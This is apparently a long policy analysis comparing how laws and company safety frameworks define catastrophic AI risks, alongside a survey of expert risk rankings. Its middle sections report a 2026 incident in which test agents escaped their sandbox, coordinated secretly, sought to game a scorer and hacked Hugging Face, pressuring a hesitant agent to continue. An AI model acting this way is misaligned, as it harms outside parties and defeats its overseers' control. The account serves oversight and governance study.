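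- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's law does not count the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It therefore measures risk against a baseline without advanced AI, as OpenAI and Meta do. The law also excludes risk from lawful activity by the federal government.

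These thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's own standard for severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. (OpenAI's legal framework mentions more than 50 "fatalities" as an example, although the statute also counts serious injuries.) But the three routes to harm that California's law covers are narrow. The table applies SB 53 and the EU Code to six invented cases.

| Case | SB 53 | EU Code |
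|---|---|---|
| A model gives a small group expert help to release a virus that kills 200 people | Covered | Named risk |
| Hackers direct a model through each step of an attack on hospitals, and 60 patients die | Probably outside, because people supervised the model | Named risk |
| A model helps attackers build armed drones that kill 100 people | Outside, because the weapons are conventional and people carry out the attack | Not named, but a risk to public security |
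| A propaganda campaign decides a national election | Outside, because nobody dies and no property is lost | Named risk |
| A model that helps to run a power grid makes an honest mistake, and 80 people die in the blackout | Probably outside, because the model neither commits a listed crime nor evades control | Not named, but a risk to critical infrastructure |
| A model acting alone defrauds a million people of $2,000 each over a year | Unclear, because the $2 billion may not come from a single incident | Not named, but a risk to economic security |

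The hospital case is the most serious gap. One of the main risks OpenAI's cyber thresholds address is people using AI to carry out larger or more frequent attacks, yet SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts largely by itself. Existing criminal penalties for hackers would be a weak justification for this gap, because criminal law also punishes people who make biological weapons, and SB 53 still covers a model that helps them.

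SB 53's single-incident requirement excludes harms that build up gradually. For these harms, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment, while they recommend thresholds and pre-release tests for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse. SB 53 does not require this monitoring, so any such requirement would have to come from another law.

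The law also does not prescribe any tests. It specifies which catastrophic risks a large developer's framework must address, but the developer decides how dangerous a model must be to require action. The developer must publish the framework, explain in it how it sets thresholds and uses them to assess those risks, and then follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The law can still add to the list of risks a company tracks, as it did when Anthropic included cyberattacks in its California framework but not in its own policy.

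### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the model's conduct had to amount to a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This included many crimes missing from California's list, such as arson, but the bill did not separately cover a model that evades control.

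Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's casualty figure and its three routes to harm. These changes reduced the number of victims required but narrowed the range of crimes. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

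In both California and New York, only the legislature can change the list of risks. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but this review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules for carrying out the RAISE Act, but those rules cannot widen the statute's definitions.

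The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control, scheming and threats to critical infrastructure. It also lists serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, which SB 53 leaves out. The department would recommend a permanent system of oversight, but Congress would have to enact it.

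### Should officials be able to change the list?

A list fixed in statute gives companies some certainty about which risks the state can penalise them for neglecting, and officials cannot expand it to target a company they dislike. The list is also hard to shorten. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework by publishing a new version, but removing a risk from SB 53 would take a public vote.

But adding a risk also takes a vote. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to add the Novichok agents to its lists, even with a simplified procedure. State legislatures can act faster, but a proposal to widen the definition could reopen old political arguments.

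California's definition changed considerably before it became law. In 2024 the legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, with a general clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. It also covered models that gave precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so it might have reached the hospital case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 became law a year later without either provision.

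Officials can act sooner if legislators delegate the list to them. The AI Office can start revising the Code without asking the European Parliament to amend the Act. But companies or foreign governments can press officials to weaken the list, and officials can weaken it with less public debate than a legislature could. Stricter rules for removing a risk than for adding one would reduce this danger.

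The EU's approach of naming some risks and requiring a general search for others is the better design. Naming risks stops a company from dropping one merely because it is hard to measure, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows. The search can cover dangers that the drafters missed. Its main weakness is that each company conducts its own search and bears the cost of dealing with whatever it finds.

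The EU's scientific panel, appointed in June 2026, could partly make up for this because it can alert the AI Office to systemic risks independently of the companies. In November its members discussed work on the four named risks and on the broader area of "socio-technical risks". They could also suggest their own topics, so the EU may be able to start studying an unlisted danger before the next review of the Code.

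## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the search for unlisted risks

The OpenAI incident that the EU is investigating began during a routine test of hacking ability in July 2026. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI left off safeguards it uses in its products. It set up the agents, copies of a model that each worked on a task, to run without internet access or contact with one another. Some of them got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

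The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the breach with its own agents until 20 July, while following up an alert about its internal network.

### What METR found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those 700 ran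 on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

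The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had before the attack began.

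The agents were fairly well organised. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents used agreed signals to claim a job or call a halt, although they still got in one another's way. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, after other agents recruited and pressured them. METR thinks the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped.

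The agents that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. The transcripts do not suggest that they set out to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought it should not do real damage to an outside company, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part.

METR's investigation was limited to dates set by OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule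 out that it had misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more certain than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

### Four places where a miss can occur

The danger was already on OpenAI's lists. The company tracked cyberattacks, and it studied long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories. Its framework for regulators also covered loss of control. But a developer can still miss a risk it has listed, because the list is only one of four places where something can go wrong.

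| Where the miss occurs | What goes wrong | OpenAI in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Nobody has listed the danger | OpenAI listed cyberattack, but not coordination among agents |
| Threshold | The level that triggers action is too high, or describes the wrong thing | OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and its strictest duties start at Critical |
| Evaluation | The tests do not reveal what a model can do or tends to do | ExploitGym scored how well agents did their tasks, not what they did when stuck |
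| Stage | The duties begin after the danger does | Safeguards for a High model were due before release, and the main model was never meant for release |

The main explanation in this case is the stage at which duties begin. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so a research model that stays inside the company could be very good at hacking without ever requiring the High safeguards.

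OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but by its own account it did not monitor all the work in which models used tools, and these evaluations were among the unmonitored work. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but it is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

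Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

It is harder to judge whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models already had. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Astra was not involved. One way to reach Critical is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's technical report says the incident shows that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had given these agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face.

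However, OpenAI defines the threshold by what "a model" can do, without specifying how many copies of it may work together or for how long. Seven hundred agents working for days might cross a threshold that one agent would not. OpenAI could make the threshold clearer by stating the number of agents and the amount of computing power it assumes.

The evaluation was also too narrow. ExploitGym was a reasonable test of whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw, but not of whether an agent given an impossible task would look for help outside. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only over time. Consistent with this, OpenAI later found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board.

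OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. This is good news for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that a test of maximum ability can put a model in its most dangerous condition, so safeguards against escape need to be in place before the test begins.

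### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI's staff had already seen some of this behaviour, a separate problem that a better list of risks would not have solved. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out that service. OpenAI closed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

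OpenAI accepts in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, published the same day, uses the weaker "could have". *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, objects to this wording and argues that nobody can dismiss models messaging each other or getting online. The criticism seems fair, at least for June, when staff had traced the activity to a particular run.

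OpenAI now requires staff to pause the work if its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule should help with dangers that nobody has listed, because staff don't have to understand what the agents are doing before they stop them.

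### Does coordination need its own category?

OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. It warns in its technical report that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that someone assessing each weakness separately would not see. Testing agents one at a time may also be misleading. The agent that hesitated over attacking an outside company might have looked safe in an individual test, but in the group, a message from another agent was enough to change its course.

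Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents have made similar boards.

The main argument against a separate category for coordination is that coordination is not itself a harm. OpenAI trains models to divide up work and communicate, so a threshold for coordination in general would apply to many useful products. The harm in July came through hacking, which OpenAI already tracked. Under the company's rules, coordination would probably be a research category, like sandbagging, because it causes harm only indirectly.

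A research category for unauthorised coordination would be sensible, since OpenAI has shown that it can measure this. Its review of a training run that contributed to the research model found that forbidden communication between agents became more common as training went on. But a new category would achieve little unless the company also tested groups of agents in its existing categories, because its thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons might otherwise still describe only what one agent can do. Group tests would be expensive to run and interpret. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits on its analysis alone.

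### Looking for dangers without a name

OpenAI learned about the agents' message board partly through side effects such as a security alert and an outage. A developer that wants to find unlisted risks sooner can use open-ended testing, reports of incidents and near misses, forecasting, and monitoring after release.

In open-ended testing, outsiders get access to a model and look for anything worrying, without a checklist. They may think of things the developer's staff would not. But few outsiders can afford to run thousands of agents for days, so they could easily miss behaviour that appears only at that scale.

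Outsiders can also find problems by studying the traces agents leave. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct what happened because the wiki's edit history was public, but they could not have done this for activity inside OpenAI's own network.

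Companies can use incident and near-miss reports to collect what their staff already know. Collman, Rogero and Brewer write in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the petroleum industry often treats a risk as "known" only when someone has formally documented it, with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit acceptance. A risk that one employee knows about but the organisation did not expect still counts as "unknown", and investigators of accidents and near misses try to get such risks documented. By this standard, OpenAI's message boards were still an unknown risk in June, even though several employees had seen them.

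Eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The voluntary framework covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, including which examples it will report and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

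OpenAI's disclosure framework could cover events that the law misses. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category. A rule about unexpected behaviour is better suited to finding new risks than one that applies only after a recognised kind of harm. However, OpenAI chooses what to disclose, and the same article cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. Disclosures will improve the list of tracked risks only if someone has to decide, after each one, whether the behaviour calls for a new threat model.

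Independent investigations can go further than a company's own reports. METR has called for investigators to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused its behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The answers matter for unlisted risks because they would help predict the next incident. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, as well as whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

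METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledges that it was wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would make investigators less dependent on invitations.

Forecasting can in principle give a warning before anything goes wrong. OpenAI had useful data for a forecast, because its records showed forbidden messages and probing of off-limits systems becoming more common during training. But it measured these trends only after the break-in. A forecaster has to think of something to measure before extending the trend, so forecasting is better at showing that a known problem is growing than at finding a new one.

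The last method, observation after release, doesn't require anyone to guess the problem in advance. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood gets worse, and then to check whether something misaligned that ChatGPT did might have caused the change. OpenAI found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain misbehaviour. This is a clever way to find problems that annoy or upset people, but it would probably miss a user who is delighted with help in planning an attack, or one the model has persuaded of something false. It also cannot detect problems in a model the company never releases, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

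### How the frameworks scored

Few companies had promised to do much of this when SaferAI, a research organisation, graded their frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion.

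Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, which the study calls the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

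Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattack, and did not define a process for detecting new threats. The gap between the median and the ceiling suggests that companies could improve fastest in governance, by copying one another. There was less good practice to copy in risk identification.

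Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company could score well by making a promise it then ignored, and would score badly if it searched for new risks without promising to. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Three of them also co-wrote the earlier paper that their benchmark came from, and another organisation might have chosen different criteria or weights. But weighting alone is unlikely to explain the near-zero marks for most companies, because weights affect the overall score and not the mark on a single criterion. OpenAI had dropped its workstream on unknown risks eight months earlier.

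### When to stop searching

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic criticism in their review of five companies' frameworks. The review is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but the views are the writers' own and not MIRI's. They argue that a framework should make a company estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it has no adequate safeguard, and the risk that remains after it has applied every safeguard. They found that almost none of the frameworks addressed these questions and none described a process for assigning probabilities to the answers.

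Collman and colleagues compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones they can't yet detect. Most of the frameworks did best at the first task and offered little on the third. The review covers versions from 2025 and earlier, and several of the companies have since replaced theirs.

One reply is that an open-ended search has no natural stopping point. A test for a known capability ends with a result, but a search that finds nothing may mean that there is nothing to find or that people looked in the wrong place. A company could keep spending indefinitely, or stop after a week and truthfully say it had searched. Any probability it gave for failing to anticipate a danger would be largely a guess, and might make the search look more thorough than it was. Collman and colleagues think even a guess is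 useful, because other people can criticise it and the company can revise it as it learns more.

One way to make the guess less arbitrary is to treat the problem as one of coverage, as *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* does. Testers map the situations a model could meet and check which ones they have sampled. The article places the July escape in a part of the map that testers had explored little or not at all. Checking coverage gives a company a reason to stop or continue, but only for the kinds of situation that somebody has mapped. The article acknowledges that the method does not deal with a model that deliberately tries to defeat the tests.

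Another possibility is to borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many problems exist:

estimated total = (number team A found × number team B found) ÷ number both found.

Suppose team A finds 12 kinds of problem, team B finds 10, and six are found by both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. If both teams had found only two of the same kinds, the estimated total would be 60. They would have found 20 between them and about 40 would remain, which would be a strong reason to keep looking.

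The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. Two teams with similar training and tools tend to find the same obvious problems, which makes the estimate too low. The method also does not measure how bad the missing problems are. A company could still use it as a warning sign. A small overlap between the teams' findings is good evidence that the search is far from finished, though a large overlap is only weak evidence that it is nearly complete.

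No search will find every risk, so a developer also needs protections that work before it has identified the danger. OpenAI's wider monitoring since August is one, and stronger isolation of its test systems is another. Both would have helped in July even if nobody had thought of agents working together.

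## What 272 experts ranked highest, set against the lists

In November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a panel of AI experts finished rating 24 kinds of AI risk, including "multi-agent risks". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the study, which MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran with the University of Queensland. One panellist worried less about a single powerful system than about many agents that coordinated, divided up work and moved too fast for people to oversee. But multi-agent risks did not make the top five in either of the study's two rankings.

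### Who took part and what they rated

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. The researchers invited some experts directly and let others nominate themselves, so the panel may be more worried about AI than experts in general. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

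The 24 risks come from a taxonomy in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which combines existing lists of AI risks. The taxonomy has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves. It drew on 43 earlier classifications when the researchers designed the study, and now covers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

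Like WHO, the researchers used the Delphi method. They ran three online rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

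The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2, minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
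| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A risk's mean severity is the average level, weighted by probability. Suppose an expert gives the five levels probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20%. The mean is

(0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.45.

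This average treats every step on the scale as equal. Moving ten percentage points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean by as much as moving them from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the second change could involve a million more deaths.

### What the panel concluded

These five risks have the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last two columns give the average probability of catastrophic harm.

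| Risk | Mean severity | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

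The order within the top five means very little, because the severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals overlap. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the panel's answers. They show how much the averages might change with a different panel of similar people, but not how wrong the whole panel might be.

Which risks make the top five also depends on the measure. With mitigations, the estimated probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI fell by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% without them. That is well above the figure for false information and about the same as the figure for competitive dynamics, but misalignment is not in the top five because the researchers ranked risks by mean severity. AI safety frameworks mainly address extreme harm, so the probability of catastrophe is the more useful measure for choosing which risks they should track.

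Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, the panel rated every risk less severe, but all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment.

The effect of mitigations is uncertain because the researchers deliberately described them briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The probabilities that started highest had the most room to fall. One expert noticed that estimates for overreliance on AI shifted by about five percentage points between the scenarios, and asked how much of this was due to a bias towards round numbers. The fall for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, may therefore be only weak evidence that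 racing between developers is easy to restrain.

Saeri and colleagues give no overall figure for how far opinions moved between rounds, although they have made their data public. Experts saw charts of the earlier ratings, one another's comments and summaries of those comments. AI wrote at least some of the summaries. Some panellists describe changing their minds. One raised their rating of the vulnerability of schools and universities to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the others' reasons. But the survey filled in people's earlier answers in later rounds, which made it easy to leave a rating alone. Stable ratings would therefore not prove that experts had reconsidered and reached the same view.

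### How the ranking compares with companies' lists

The panel and the companies agree most about weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. The table compares the categories in the main frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with the panel's top five risks and the two others that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

| Risk in the study | Closest tracked categories |
|---|---|
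| Dangerous capabilities | AI research at all but Meta; misalignment or loss of control at all but OpenAI; manipulation at Google DeepMind |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons at all four; cyberattack at all but Anthropic |
| Competitive dynamics | None |
| Power centralization | None |
| False information | None |
| Environmental harm | None |
| Inequality and unemployment | None |

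Even where the experts' rankings agree with the lists, they are less informative than they look, because the experts scored broad groups of risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deception, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, weapons development, AI research, self-proliferation and a model's awareness of its own situation. OpenAI tracks some of these, studies others as research categories and has removed persuasion. A high score for the whole group doesn't show whether OpenAI sorted them correctly. Similarly, the score for "weapons and cyberattacks" doesn't show whether Anthropic should add cyberattacks to its policy, because experts could not rate hacking separately from biological weapons.

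The study defines **competitive dynamics** as a race in which companies or states develop and deploy AI so quickly that they are more likely to release unsafe systems. A threshold doesn't suit this risk, because a test of a model would give the same result however many rivals its developer had. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, who calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

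A framework can address competition without setting a threshold for it, but the current ones do this weakly. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, partly because less careful companies might carry on. Both policies may be realistic, but they let competition loosen a company's precautions. A company could set a minimum period for safety testing and announce whenever it cut that period short. One panellist suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company, which would set minimum standards and let them police one another.

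Much of the risk from **power centralization** also lies outside any model. One expert cited as evidence that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, now mostly AI companies, made up 38% of the index. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on models cannot resolve problems like this, which call for competition policy, labour protections and governance. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says only that guardrails on models alone may not be enough.

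The four companies do seem to have overlooked one part of the risk, since none has a category for misuse by the people who control a model. Governments and companies currently need many people to work for them, and those people can refuse. A model that could replace officials, analysts or soldiers would weaken that check on power. Developers could test for this ability, and they also decide who gets to use such a model, including their own executives. Thresholds for AI research might help indirectly, because a company that automated its research could pull far ahead of everyone else. The EU Code goes a little further by listing concentration of power as an example of a risk developers should consider.

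**False information** in this study means AI systems misleading people inadvertently, for instance by making up facts. The taxonomy lists deliberate propaganda as a separate risk, which is closer to Google DeepMind's manipulation category. Developers can test how often a model gets facts wrong, so measurement is not the main obstacle. A catastrophe would probably build up from many small errors, which people could correct along the way. Ordinary quality testing and monitoring after release therefore suit this risk better than a threshold, though a hospital or emergency service would need stricter tests for its own use.

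Companies and the panel may also mean different things by the size of a risk. OpenAI and Meta ask what harm advanced AI adds to what people could already do. The researchers did not specify a baseline, and one expert asked whether "harm" meant the total or only the difference that AI makes. The distinction matters a lot for misinformation, which was common long before chatbots. Another panellist thought AI would add less harm than many people expect because the public already gets so much misinformation from sources such as television news. Both assessments could therefore be right if a risk scored highly in the study but failed the companies' "net new" test.

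The case against thresholds is clearest for environmental harm. A data centre uses electricity and water whether or not the model it runs is dangerous, and regulators can measure both directly. Unemployment depends partly on what models can do, but a developer cannot decide how other companies treat their staff. One expert compared developers to solar panel makers, whom nobody expects to support coal miners who lose their jobs.

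The typical expert expected more of developers than that, and rated developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all 24 risks. The panel rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. These ratings are a good reason for developers to address the risks missing from their lists, but they don't show that developers should do so by setting thresholds. The researchers asked only about responsibility in general, not which measures would work. In the inequality for deciding whether to list a risk, the panel's ratings help estimate how likely and how large the loss is, but not *r*, the share of it that listing would prevent.

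The same team plans to check whether companies' public documents match the experts' concerns, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A fair comparison would have to include companies' other policies as well as their frameworks. Otherwise it would penalise a company for lacking a threshold on competition, even though such a threshold would do little good.

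### Unequal kinds of catastrophe

The study's biggest weakness is that "catastrophic" covers events of very different severity. Both more than a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion count as catastrophic. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would together lose that much if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The level below includes both an authoritarian takeover and a financial loss of $100 million. The researchers acknowledge that the harms within each level may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to quantify.

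Losses can also add up over the five years. One panellist treated fraud costing $20 billion a year as catastrophic, apparently because it would total $100 billion by 2030. California's law would exclude much of this because it requires the damage to come from a single incident. OpenAI's standard for severe harm has a similar financial threshold to the study's but a far lower threshold for deaths. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" in the study might therefore mean a 10% chance of mass death for one risk and of a large but survivable economic loss for another.

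After a trial with six experts, the researchers raised the minimum for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. At least one panellist noticed that this left no level on the scale for losses between the two figures.

### Overlapping risks and different raters

Many of the 24 risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If its developer had rushed the release, it would also fit under "competitive dynamics". One expert raised their rating for competition after deciding that it could be an underlying cause of many other disasters.

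This is why MIT Sloan warns against combining the probabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 were different names for the same catastrophe, the chance would be only 10%. The actual figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the experts did not estimate it.

Different groups of experts also rated different risks. Each expert chose the fields they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This kept people from guessing about unfamiliar subjects, but specialists may be unusually worried about their own field. Two risks could therefore have different ratings because different people rated them. The high result for environmental harm deserves particular caution because so few people rated it.

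A separate question avoids this problem. The researchers showed every expert all 24 risks and asked for the three that concerned them most.

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Power centralization moves up to second in this top five, while competitive dynamics and false information are not on the list. Of the three highly ranked risks that companies seldom track, it therefore has the most consistent support. The list also includes two risks to public debate, deliberate influence campaigns and the loss of a shared view of reality. This gives more support to Google DeepMind's decision to track manipulation than to OpenAI's decision to remove it. But each risk was a top concern for less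 than a third of the panel.

### What the 10% line means

The probabilities are averages of what experts believe. Nobody has checked them against how often such events happen, and for most of these catastrophes nobody could. The researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than their forecasting record, and they note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They found the results broadly in line with those of forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten. That is a loose check, since a true probability of 2% would pass it as easily as one of 20%. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they asked about much larger disasters, one of which required 800 million deaths.

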